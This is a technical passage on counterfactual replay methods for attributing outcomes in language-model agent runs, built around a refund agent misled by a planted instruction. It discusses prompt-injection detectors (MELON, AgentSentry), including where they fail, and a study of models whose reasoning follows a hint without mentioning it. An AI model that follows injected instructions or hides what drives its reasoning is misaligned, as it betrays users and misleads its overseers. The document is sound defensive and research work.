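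$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S) \big]$$

where $S$ contains the steps that come before $k$ in each order. The irrelevant third step never changes $v$, so only the order of the other two matters here.

| Order of keeping the errors | Added by step 0 | Added by step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0, then step 1 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Step 1, then step 0 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
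| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Shah's tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and almost zero for the third. The three estimates added up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91.

The tool samples random orders because there are too many to try them all. Even ten steps give 1,024 sets $S$, and replaying each one 50 times would take 51,200 replays. Shah also runs new replays each time a set comes up again, because reusing the earlier estimate would make the intervals too narrow.

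An equal split is reasonable for two independent errors, but less clearly so when one step follows from another. On Mahale's chain, the Shapley values for the recorded run are 0.35 for the retrieval and 0.15 for the tool call, whereas the placebo comparison gives 0.45 and 0.05. The Shapley value gives the tool call more credit because half the orders fix it before the retrieval, as if it had not depended on what the agent retrieved.

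Keeping a later action while changing an earlier one can also create situations that would never occur. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses an example from philosophy. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, only because they saw the antidote go in, and the victim survives. If we remove the antidote but keep the poison, the victim dies, which makes the antidote seem to have saved a life even though there would have been no poison without it. A replay in which the assassin decides again gives the more sensible answer, that the victim would have survived either way.

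### Two causes that are each enough

The opposite problem arises when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the bad outcome. For example, if a late parcel and a planted instruction would each have led to the refund, changing only one would not prevent it.

Letting the agent continue after each redraw changes the result but doesn't improve it. Suppose again that each step goes wrong in 30% of redraws. Redrawing step 0 also redraws step 1, and the rate of bad outcomes falls from 1 to $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. Redrawing step 1 changes nothing, because the error at step 0 is enough to cause the bad outcome. The earlier error now gets all the credit, 0.49, whereas the later error got most of it when both were necessary. The Shapley value gives each step 0.245. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in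 teams of agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing any one agent changes nothing, since its clone can do the work.

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested several methods on simulated payment systems, where lost or delayed messages, rather than the agent's actions, often caused the losses. In 126 cases, a loss occurred only when two faults were both present. Repairing the faults one at a time identified a true cause in every case, because removing either one prevented the loss. In 70 other cases, either fault alone was enough to cause the loss, and the same method never identified the cause.

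Of Sharma's successful methods, the one that needed the fewest replays searches for the smallest set of messages whose repair removes the loss. It tries single messages first, then pairs if no single message works. It succeeded in every planted case with faulty messages and needed an average of 2.3 replays per case. The Shapley calculation also succeeded but needed an average of 280.1. The search is therefore usually enough for deciding what to repair, but an investigator who has to divide a loss between several parties needs the Shapley value or another rule for sharing it.

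These replay counts are low because Sharma's agents were fixed procedures that always responded the same way. A language model's responses can vary, so each of those replays would have to be run several times.

One of Sharma's cases also shows that redrawing only the agent's actions can misplace the blame. A customer's payment for a $24.99 order had gone through, but the confirmation never reached the agent, so it escalated the case instead of shipping the goods. The seller ended up $28 worse off. A method that could change only the agent's actions attributed the loss to the agent's failure to ship at the first step, when it had no evidence of the payment. Replays that also repaired messages traced the loss to the missing confirmation and a second message that arrived out of order. In the refund example, an investigator should likewise test the order record and the customer's message as well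 as the agent's steps.

### From constructed models to language-model agents

Shah and Mahale validated their estimators only on constructed models, in which they had decided beforehand which steps mattered. This check is necessary, because an estimator that fails it can't be trusted on real agent runs. But the constructed models used coin flips, which are very different from a language model's choice among thousands of possible replies. They also had only three or four steps, so success on them does not show how many replays a 60-step run would need.

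*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence from an actual language-model agent. The agent, which ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, did tasks in a simulated household. At each of 172 points in its runs, Zhang compared the agent's original action with four alternatives, continuing the run 16 times from each of the five actions. Zhang then repeated the procedure with new random draws, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

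The two sets of estimates agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (correlation 0.736) but much less on how the 172 points ranked (rank correlation 0.330). The most likely explanation is that a few large effects appeared in both sets, while most effects were small and their order was largely due to chance. This would fit Shen and colleagues' finding that few points in a run matter much. Rankings within a single run were more consistent, with a median correlation of 0.600, but Zhang could calculate this for only 29 of the 43 runs.

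With 16 continuations for each action, only 3 of the 172 effects had an interval that excluded zero. An investigator who runs a similar number may find a step that changed the outcome dramatically, but shouldn't rely on a full ranking of the steps. It would be more efficient to run a few replays from every point, look for large changes in the average outcome, and then run many new replays around the steps where those changes occurred. The final estimate should use only the new replays, because when a step is chosen for its large effect in a small sample, part of that effect is often due to chance.

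## Using the same random numbers in both runs

A replay can show whether the agent would have paid on the disputed occasion without the planted instruction only if it reuses the original run's random draws. Removing the instruction changes the model's probabilities, so auditors first have to decide what counts as the same draw from different probabilities.

### Sampling as a fixed function

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write the sampler as a function with no randomness of its own:

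$$t_i = f(p_i, u_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the list of probabilities the model computes for token $i$, and $u_i$ is noise, meaning random numbers drawn independently of the context. The noise is the only source of randomness in the run. An edit changes the probabilities to $p'_i$ but doesn't change the noise, so the token in the edited run is $f(p'_i, u_i)$, and the rest of the text follows without any new randomness.

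Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token, so that a replay from the middle of the run can regenerate the same noise. If they saved only the original seed, the replay would start again with the first token's noise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's first snapshots had the same problem with tool failures. Saving the generator's state takes much less space than storing one random number for every entry in the vocabulary.

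If nobody saved the random numbers, an investigator can still generate ones that could have produced the text. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) does this with student essays, to produce an improved version that stays close to the original. For each token in the essay, it draws random numbers that would have made the sampler pick that token. Many sets of random numbers meet this condition, so an auditor would repeat the process and get a probability instead of a yes or no. The method needs the model's scores for every possible token.

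### Three ways to share the noise

Suppose the refund agent makes its decision by sampling one token: "refund", "refuse" or "escalate". With the planted instruction, the probabilities are $p = (0.30, 0.40, 0.30)$. Without it, they are $q = (0.10, 0.54, 0.36)$. Independent draws from $p$ and $q$ would give the same token only 35% of the time.

One way to share the noise is to draw a single number $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and give each token a stretch of that range as long as its probability. With the instruction, "refund" covers 0 to 0.30, "refuse" 0.30 to 0.70, and "escalate" the rest. Without it, the boundaries move to 0.10 and 0.64. The draws agree when $u$ lands where a token's two stretches overlap. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the running totals of the probabilities, then

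$$\Pr(\text{same token}) = \sum_i \max\big(0,\ \min(P_i, Q_i) - \max(P_{i-1}, Q_{i-1})\big)$$

which is $0.10 + 0.34 + 0.30 = 0.74$.

The Gumbel-max method draws a separate number $g_i$ for each token from the Gumbel distribution, by computing $-\log(-\log u)$ from an even draw $u$. It adds $g_i$ to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. When both runs use the same $g_i$, the chance of agreement, as Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) show in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, is

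$$\Pr(\text{same token}) = \sum_j \frac{1}{\sum_i \max\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}, \frac{q_i}{q_j}\right)}$$

In the example this is $\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{2.5} + \frac{1}{3.5} \approx 0.786$.

Maximal coupling gives the highest agreement that any method can reach:

$$\Pr(\text{same token}) = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i) = 1 - \text{TV}(p, q)$$

The total variation distance TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. Here it is 0.20, so the draws agree 80% of the time. The method keeps an original token $a$ with probability $\min(1, q_a/p_a)$. If it doesn't keep the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that became more likely, in proportion to how much their probabilities rose. It therefore keeps an original "refund" with probability one third and always keeps "refuse" or "escalate".

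Maximal coupling needs both lists of probabilities. If the log does not contain the original probabilities, the investigator also has to run the model on the original context, which Mahale counts as one extra pass per step. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, prove that no single function of probabilities and noise reaches the maximum agreement for every pair of lists. Maximal coupling can therefore pair two known runs, but no sampler could have produced the original run by following it for every possible edit. Gumbel-max always achieves at least half the maximum agreement, and usually much more.

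Using a single uniform number guarantees no such minimum rate of agreement. When one token gains probability, the boundaries of all the tokens after it shift. Mahale compared the methods on artificial distributions about 0.18 apart, with vocabularies from 32 to 100,000 tokens. With maximal coupling, the two samples matched 82% of the time in every case. With a single uniform number, they matched between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending on the vocabulary size and how evenly the probability was spread.

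### Which counterfactual is true

If the uniform number was 0.65, the agent writes "refuse" with the instruction and "escalate" without it, even though the edit raised the chance of "refuse" more than that of "escalate". This switch never happens with Gumbel-max. The table gives the chance of each token after the edit, for each token the agent might have written originally.

| Original token | One uniform number | Gumbel-max | Maximal coupling |
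|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Refund 33%, refuse 67% | Refund 33%, refuse 42%, escalate 25% | Refund 33%, refuse 47%, escalate 20% |
| Refuse | Refuse 85%, escalate 15% | Refuse 100% | Refuse 100% |
| Escalate | Escalate 100% | Escalate 95%, refuse 5% | Escalate 100% |

In all three columns, the agent refunds 30% of the time with the instruction and 10% without it, and the other rates match too, so a million more runs of either arm would not distinguish between them. With the uniform number, the result also depends on the order of the vocabulary. If "escalate" came before "refuse", a draw of 0.65 would give "refuse" in both runs, and every refund that the edit prevented would become an escalation instead of a refusal.

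Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, met this problem when they asked which patients would have survived under a different treatment policy. Since data could not decide, they proposed a principle called counterfactual stability. If the original outcome was $i$, the outcome after the edit can be $j$ only if

$$\frac{q_j}{p_j} > \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

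Stability requires that the outcome change only if some alternative became more likely relative to the original outcome. In the example, the probability of "refuse" grew by a factor of 1.35 and that of "escalate" by 1.2, so stability rules out a switch from "refuse" to "escalate". Gumbel-max satisfies this requirement because the noise stays fixed, so another token can overtake the original one only if its probability grew by a larger factor.

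The principle is intuitive, but it favours one kind of answer. With only two outcomes, it means that an edit that makes refunds rarer can never cause a refund in a run that had none. In the earlier case with refund rates of 80% and 30%, the chance that removing the instruction would have prevented the refund could be anything from 62.5% to 87.5%. If a single draw decided the refund and the principle held, that chance would be 62.5%, the lowest value in the range. In a dispute over the payment, the assumption would therefore help the side arguing that the refund would have happened anyway.

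Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, argue that stability must be justified by knowledge of the subject. In their example, the outcomes "bad", "better" and "best" have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Suppose doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone. For a patient whose untreated outcome was "better", stability still allows "bad" under treatment, because treatment makes "better" less likely but leaves the probability of "bad" unchanged. Gumbel-max gives this a probability of about 6%. Haugh and Singal also found other mechanisms that satisfy stability, so stability does not single out Gumbel-max.

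They instead compute the lowest and highest answers over all mechanisms that fit the data, and add assumptions only where someone can defend them. They apply this method to the case of a patient who died of breast cancer after an insurer wrongly refused to cover scans. A court would want to know the chance that the scans would have saved her. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives formulas for such bounds in step-by-step decision problems, with stability as an optional assumption. In the three-token example, the chance that an original refund would have happened anyway could be anywhere from 0 to one third, and all three ways of sharing noise give one third.

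Unlike a patient, a language model has a sampler whose code people can read. The default sampler in the machine-learning library PyTorch is a form of Gumbel-max. If the server ran that code and someone saved the noise, there is a definite answer to what the program would have written after the edit. It is less clear that this answer should settle who is responsible for a refund. Two shops could use agents with identical probabilities but different samplers and get different answers about the same payment, even though no customer could tell the agents apart. Auditors should therefore name the sampler when they report a counterfactual. Many agents also sample only from the most likely tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues warn that Gumbel-max may then no longer be stable.

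### How many runs sharing saves

Sharing noise is also useful to an investigator who only wants to compare rates. If $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are the outcomes of a pair of runs, one from each arm, the variance of their difference is

$$\text{Var}(Y_A - Y_B) = \text{Var}(Y_A) + \text{Var}(Y_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_A, Y_B)$$

The covariance term is zero when the two runs use independent random numbers. If they share random numbers that tend to shift both outcomes in the same direction, the covariance is positive, so the difference between the outcomes varies less, while its average stays the same.

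Using the same random numbers reduces the number of runs most when the effect is small. Telling apart refund rates of 0.40 and 0.35 took 1,468 independent runs per arm. If a single random draw, the same in both runs, decided each refund, the two runs would differ in only 5% of pairs, always in the same direction, and about 150 pairs would be enough. For rates of 0.80 and 0.30, the requirement falls only from 12 runs per arm to about 8 pairs.

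Actual savings are smaller, because an answer usually depends on many tokens. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used the same noise for different models answering the same questions. On multiple-choice questions in computer science, they needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters with the same accuracy. The saving reached 75% for very similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, and disappeared for very different ones. An auditor who deletes one sentence from a prompt is comparing a model with itself, so the saving should be relatively large as long as the deletion has little effect on the output.

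Sharing noise can also change which model ranks first. In one experiment, GPT-4o judged pairs of answers to 500 questions. With independent draws, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit compressed copy tied for first place. With shared noise, the two models' answers tied more often, and the original model alone ranked first.

A small example explains how this can happen. Three models answer two questions, and each answer is either the preferred one or not.

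| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the preferred answer, question 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Chance of the preferred answer, question 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average win rate, independent draws | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.162 |
| Average win rate, shared noise | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

Model 1 ranks last with independent draws and first with shared noise. It gives the preferred answer 70% of the time, slightly more often than the others, so the shared-noise ranking seems fairer here. The rankings differ because a win rate depends on which answers are compared, and sharing noise changes the pairs without changing how often each model gives each answer.

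An auditor faces the same problem with a statement like "the edit changed the outcome in 62% of pairs". Independent draws gave that figure for refund rates of 80% and 30%, but one shared stable draw would give 50%. The difference in refund rates is 50 percentage points either way, so that difference is safer to report.

### Sharing the environment's luck

Chance events outside the model can affect a run more than the model's own randomness. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) replayed 32 saved moments with and without an agent's attempts to put out a simulated fire, to measure how much the attempts helped. When the two replays used independent random draws for the fire's spread, the variance of the measured effect was 934 times larger than with shared draws. Nearly half of the measurements were negative with independent draws, compared with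 none with shared draws. In the game Craftax, *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) shared only the game's randomness between branches and let the agent choose its actions independently. Sharing the game's randomness removed about 69% of the spread between branches. At least some of the remaining spread came from the agent making different choices later in each branch.

Outside a simulator, nobody has a record of the environment's noise. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, try to infer it. Their agent configures a 5G base station on an operator's written instructions and reports how the mobile network performed. The operator then asks what would have happened with different instructions. The software recorded the agent's own noise during the original run. A neural network estimates which simulator conditions would best explain the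 mobile network measurements from that run. The method then replays the agent with the new instructions, its recorded noise and the inferred conditions.

The test used a detailed emulator to stand in for a real network and a simpler simulator to make the predictions. Over 100 cases, the simulator's average error in predicting data speed was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the emulator with the new instructions and fresh randomness. For delays, the errors were 0.35 and 0.52. Inferring the conditions of the original occasion helped more than having access to the emulator itself. However, the researchers obtained the true answers by rerunning the emulator with its original seed, so those answers depend on how the emulator uses its random numbers, which is again a choice of mechanism.

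*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* also offers a statistical guarantee. The method generates several possible reports, and calibration on cases with known answers determines when it can stop. With a probability chosen in advance, the set contains at least one report close to the true one. The guarantee applies across cases like those used for calibration, so an auditor cannot use it to certify the answer for any single run. It also does not show which report in the set is the right one. The conference version of the paper, presented at ICML in 2026, also covers drone navigation.

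### When the two runs stop corresponding

Shared noise keeps two runs similar only while their contexts are similar. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue with the same noise. The next sentence was identical and the one after it began the same way, but then the stories diverged. Lyra ends up alone and full of regret, while Maeve is reunited with a lost love. With fresh noise, the stories diverged after a few words.

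Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, give a lower limit on how long two runs stay together. If the next-token probabilities in the two runs are never more than $\epsilon$ apart in total variation while the texts agree, the chance that $L$ tokens in a row are identical is at least

$$\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}\right)^L$$

For $\epsilon = 0.001$, this guarantees 82% for 100 tokens but only 14% for 1,000. Agents often write far more than 1,000 tokens in a run.

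Once one run has an extra word, the positions after it no longer match. The noise that favoured "refund" at position 57 of the original may apply in the middle of an order number in the other run. Surio and colleagues reduce this problem by computing the noise from a key, as Mahale also recommends. Their key consists of the run, the turn, the line within the turn and the position within the line, so a longer message in turn 2 does not shift the noise in turn 3.

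They tested this on agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, so the model's sampling was the only source of randomness. For 1,036 decisions, they compared the effect measured from one pair of runs with a reference value based on 128 runs. Keyed noise removed 57% of the variance, while one seed for the whole run removed 29%. Among decisions that made a noticeable difference, the measured effect had the wrong sign in 6.9% of cases with keyed noise, 14.8% with a single seed and 20.4% with independent noise. Sharing random numbers helped most when the decision had little effect, removing 72% of the variance for the smallest effects and 21% for the largest. These agents made at most a handful of searches, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain in runs with dozens of tool calls.

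Choosing the key means deciding which events in the two runs count as the same. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026), which discusses simulations of populations, argues that software can't make this decision for the researcher. Suppose the original refund agent looked up the order once and the lookup failed by chance. If the edited agent checks the customer's address before looking up the order, a key based on each call's position in the run would make the address check fail. A key based on the tool and the order number would make the order lookup fail again. But if the edited agent looks up the order twice, someone still has to decide whether the second lookup should fail too. Adding detail to the key makes fewer events match, and with enough detail the two runs become in effect independent.

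If the investigator only wants to compare rates, a poor match reduces precision but leaves the average difference correct, because each run is still a normal sample of the agent's behaviour as long as no key repeats within it. A poor match is more serious for a claim about a single occasion, because after the runs diverge, the replay still gives a definite ending, but that ending may depend on an arbitrary numbering of tokens and calls.

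Few auditors of hosted models can use any of these methods, which require a server that computes the same probabilities each time, and either the probabilities of all the tokens or control over the noise. The companies that run the models could provide this, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that they should share token probabilities with benchmarking platforms. An outside auditor typically gets only the text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and so can offer only a range for the disputed payment.

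## Separating direct from mediated effects

Deleting the planted instruction can prevent the refund in two ways. The agent may no longer see the instruction to pay when it reaches the refund call at $a_3$. Or the deletion may change what the agent writes at $a_2$, which then makes the refund call less likely. A developer installing a filter needs to know which route matters more to decide where to put it.

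### Three effects of one edit

Epidemiologists had the same problem with medical treatments. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives the example of quitting smoking, which may prevent heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure. In 1992, James Robins and Sander Greenland asked how much of the benefit would remain if people quit but their blood pressure stayed as it would have been had they kept smoking. They called this the pure direct effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl kept the idea but called it the natural direct effect.

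For an agent, let $x$ be the original input and $x'$ the edited one. $M(x)$ stands for the later steps that follow from $x$, and $Y(x', M(x))$ is the outcome when the input is edited but the later steps are as they would have been without the edit. Then

$$\text{total} = E[Y(x', M(x'))] - E[Y(x, M(x))]$$

$$\text{direct} = E[Y(x', M(x))] - E[Y(x, M(x))]$$

$$\text{mediated} = E[Y(x', M(x'))] - E[Y(x', M(x))]$$

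The direct and mediated effects add up to the total. The table illustrates this with the earlier refund rates of 80% and 30% and two invented ones. Here the mediator is the agent's statement at $a_2$.

| Planted instruction at $a_3$ | Statement at $a_2$ | Refund rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Written with the instruction present | 80% |
| Deleted | Written with the instruction present | 70% |
| Present | Written with the instruction deleted | 45% |
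| Deleted | Written with the instruction deleted | 30% |

The total effect of the deletion is −50 percentage points. Its direct effect is 70 − 80 = −10 points, and its mediated effect is 30 − 70 = −40 points. A filter that deleted the instruction just before the refund call would therefore have only a fifth of the effect that an earlier filter could have.

An investigator can isolate a direct effect by holding the later steps constant, but Pearl points out that holding variables constant can't isolate an indirect effect. Pearl instead leaves the input unchanged and sets the mediator to the value it would have had after the edit. In the table, this means keeping the instruction and replacing the statement, which gives 45 − 80 = −35 points. The result differs from −40 because the statement has slightly less effect when the instruction is present. Anyone reporting a mediated effect should therefore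 say whether the input was original or edited.

Nobody can give a patient the blood pressure they would have had under a different treatment, so Pearl needed strong assumptions to estimate direct and mediated effects from data. With an agent, the investigator can run the equivalent combination by having the agent write $a_2$ with the instruction present, copying that statement into a context without the instruction, and letting the agent continue.

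The investigator still has to choose which steps to hold. If the outcome is whether the agent calls the refund tool, holding $a_3$ as well would produce a refund in every replay, and the direct effect would be zero by construction. The investigator can also use one fixed text in both arms, such as "this order qualifies for a refund". Statisticians call the resulting difference a controlled direct effect, and its size depends on the text. If the text were a firm refusal, the agent might almost never pay in either arm, and deleting the instruction would seem to have no effect.

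### Pinning the later steps of the four-step chain

Mahale holds, or "pins", every later step at the action it took in the recorded run. In the four-step chain, the retrieval at step 1 and the tool call at step 3 both had the value 1, and each contributed half of the outcome. With the original random draws, the total effect of redrawing step 1 was −0.50.

Now suppose step 3 stays pinned at 1. The outcome is then $0.5\,a_1 + 0.5$, which is 1 in half the redraws and 0.5 in the other half, for an average of 0.75. The direct effect is $0.75 - 1 = -0.25$. The remaining −0.25 is the mediated effect, which arises because step 3 normally copies step 1. Redrawing step 3 has a direct effect of −0.05 and no mediated effect, since no step follows it.

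Mahale calculates the mediated effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total, so the two effects always add up to the total, even if the software is wrong. An earlier version of the paper presented this agreement as a check, but Mahale has since removed it. Comparing each estimate with the value worked out by hand is a more useful test.

The total effect has to come from replays that reuse the original draws. Otherwise the false effect of −0.50 at the irrelevant step 0 would be counted as a mediated effect, because that step's direct effect is zero.

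Separating the effects also helps in the one run in ten where the retrieval's direct and mediated effects cancel, making its total effect zero. If step 1 was 1 and step 3 was 0, holding step 3 at 0 gives a direct effect of −0.25, so the mediated effect must be +0.25.

### When the pinned action no longer fits

A pinned action may be one that the agent would rarely take after the edit. If redrawing step 1 gives the same value as before, the agent would take the pinned action at step 3 in 90% of cases, but if step 1 changes, it would do so in only 10%. The direct effect comes entirely from the replays in which step 1 changed, so it depends on pinning an action where the agent would usually take a different one.

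Averaging the two percentages hides the problem, because the average is 50% however closely step 3 follows step 1. If step 3 copied step 1 in 99% of cases, for example, the two percentages would be 99% and 1%. Mahale therefore reports them separately and recommends treating the mediated effect as a rough bound when the second percentage is small. This limits the method, since a replay that separates two steps becomes less realistic the more reliably the earlier step determines the later one.

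In the refund case, the agent might almost never write "I will refund this order in full" after the investigator deletes the instruction. If the investigator pins that statement anyway, the agent may abandon the plan because nothing else in its context supports it. The replay then measures how the agent deals with an unexplained statement. To estimate how serious this problem is, the investigator can sample $a_2$ many times without the instruction and count how often the agent writes something similar.

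### Request and planted text: a two-by-two design

Pinning can also help determine whether an action comes from the user's request or from something the agent read while carrying it out. A request affects an action both directly and by leading the agent to fetch emails, web pages or records that influence the action. An investigator can save the fetched content and then vary the request and the content separately.

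Suppose the customer asks for help with an order, and the agent then reads content connected with it. The table gives invented refund rates for when that content is the planted instruction and for when it is an ordinary record of a late delivery.

| What the agent sees | Planted instruction | Delivery record |
|---|---|---|
| Request and content | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Content alone | 0.8 | 0 |
| Request alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
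| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the content lowers the refund rate from 0.9 to 0.1 in both versions. This shows that the refund depended on the content, but not whether the content was an injected instruction or legitimate evidence. Dependence alone isn't a fault, because a useful agent has to change its behaviour in response to some of what it reads.

When the agent sees the content without a user request, the planted instruction produces a refund 80% of the time and the delivery record never does. The request adds 10 percentage points to the refund rate and the instruction adds 80, whether or not the other is present. With the record, 80 percentage points of the refund rate arise only when the agent sees both the request and the record, as one would expect when a user sets a task and a document supplies the facts for it.

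### MELON and AgentSentry

Some security detectors run such comparisons while an agent is working. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the first two rows of the table. Before the agent acts on what its tools have returned, MELON sends the same content to the model again but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the text. If the agent is about to make a tool call similar to one from these masked replays, MELON stops the run. It also keeps the calls from earlier replays, because an agent may do part of the user's task before it follows an injected instruction.

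On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases, MELON reduced the average success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%. It raised false alarms on nine of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. The agent then takes the same actions with or without the user's request, so the replay can't show that the user wanted them. Zhu and colleagues consider these alarms justified, because following unchecked instructions is risky even when the user asks for it. MELON roughly doubles the cost of calling the model, and with it the agent completed 68% of harmless tasks, down from 80%. It also compares only tool calls, so it can't detect an instruction that affects only what the agent writes to the user.

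Two rows are not enough when the request and the content would each lead to the same action. If the request alone would have produced the refund, the masked replay still contains a refund call, and MELON blocks an action the agent would have taken anyway. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds the other two rows. The software first prompts the model, with the user's request masked, to identify passages in the content that are meant to control it, and removes them. The agent then proposes its next action under four conditions, with the request either present or masked and the content either original or cleaned.

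Let $p$ be the share of replays in which the agent proposes a given action. The two most important scores are

$$S^L = p(\text{request, original}) - p(\text{request, cleaned})$$

$$S^M = p(\text{masked, original}) - p(\text{masked, cleaned})$$

$S^L$ measures whether the agent's next action disappears when the software removes the suspicious passages but keeps the user's request. $S^M$ measures this for the action the agent proposes when the request is masked. With the invented rates for the planted instruction, both are 0.8. A delivery record contains no suspicious passage to remove, so the agent still chooses the refund and $S^L$ is zero.

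The software raises an alarm if both scores are above zero. It can also raise one if the scores shift over three successive tool results, or if the agent is about to take an action that an earlier masked replay linked to a suspicious passage. In one traced run, $S^M$ was 1 from the first tool result onwards, but $S^L$ stayed at 0 for two steps because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. At the third step, $S^L$ rose to 1 and the software intervened.

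With AgentSentry, no attack succeeded in 949 cases on each of three older models, so the true success rate for such cases is probably below 0.39%. Without a defence, attacks succeeded at average rates between 26% and 39%. AgentSentry raised false alarms on two, four and five of 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model. In a separate case study on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that run on a user's own computer, it raised alarms in 113 of 120 attacked workflows and two of 60 harmless ones.

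The comparison with the request in place is worth running because it reduces interventions in harmless workflows. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues relied on the masked replay alone and removed any suspicious passages it found. Attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the software intervened in 21 of 36 harmless workflows instead of 6. On one group of 560 attacked tasks, the agent completed 92% of the users' requests when it continued from the cleaned content, but only 55% when the software ended the run at each alarm.

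The replays made harmless tasks take 2.2 times as long and use 2.5 times as many tokens, and roughly doubled both for attacked tasks. Protection was weaker on long tasks, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. The scores also can't show whether a claim in the content is true, since a false claim contains no instruction to remove.

AgentSentry normally runs each condition once, with random sampling switched off, so each score is 0 or 1. The outputs of hosted models can still vary, and Zhang and colleagues attribute one of the seven missed workflows on OpenClaw to this. The low false alarm rates suggest that chance differences rarely trigger the detector, but a single alarm is still weak evidence in an investigation after the fact. An investigator has time to repeat all four conditions and estimate how often each one scores 1.

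False alarm rates also vary between studies. When Zhang and colleagues tested MELON, it raised false alarms on 14% to 24% of harmless tasks. The rate with GPT-4o was 24%, whereas MELON's developers had found 9%. The benchmark had changed between the two studies, and GPT-4o may have changed too.

### Moving reasoning written under a hint

A model's written reasoning can also be a mediator. In an experiment separate from their blackmail work, Macar and colleagues gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each version 100 times and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points.

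For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that had reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, had the model continue from there 100 times, and recorded the answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. In the notation above, this is $Y(\text{no hint}, M(\text{hint}))$. Because the prompt no longer contains the hint, the hint can affect the answer only through the copied sentences.

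As the copied text got longer, the model usually gave the hinted answer gradually more often, and no single sentence caused most of the rise. The model also did not immediately detect a problem with the reasoning. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint "nudges" many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all their runs, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

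This is good evidence that the hint can work through the reasoning, but the curves probably exaggerate how much. Macar and colleagues selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and any finished piece of reasoning makes its own conclusion more likely as it nears the end. Copying unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer by chance, as a comparison, would show how much of the rise is due to the hint. Estimating the average mediated effect would also require randomly chosen reasoning from the hinted runs, whatever answer it reached. The figure for "Wait" doesn't have this problem, because it compares all the runs with and without hints.

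The reverse transplant would measure the direct effect. The investigator would take reasoning written without the hint, place it after a prompt that contains the hint, and check whether the model's final answer still shifts towards the hinted one.

Macar and colleagues studied mediation in another way. They had a model decide whether to interview a job applicant, keeping the résumé the same while changing the name to suggest a different sex or ethnicity. They then grouped similar sentences in the model's reasoning and measured how often each group appeared under each name and how much it changed the chance of an interview. A group can mediate part of the name's effect only if it appears more often under one name than another and also changes the chance of an interview. Remarks that the applicant was overqualified, for instance, strongly favoured rejection, but they would explain none of the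 difference between names if they appeared equally often under each.

### Changing the history but not the world

An agent's earlier actions can affect its later ones through its memory of them and through the changes they made to its environment. If an investigator restores a saved moment and edits only the agent's history, leaving the environment as it was, any resulting change in its behaviour is a controlled direct effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe this as the effect of what the agent is shown, given the state the world was actually in.

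If the investigator edits the agent's history but not its environment, the two may contradict each other, as when a mistaken refund is deleted from the agent's context but left in the ledger. If the agent never checks the ledger again, the mistake can influence it only through the history, so the edit removes all of that influence. If the agent does check, it finds a refund that its history doesn't include, a mismatch much like a pinned action that no longer fits the situation.

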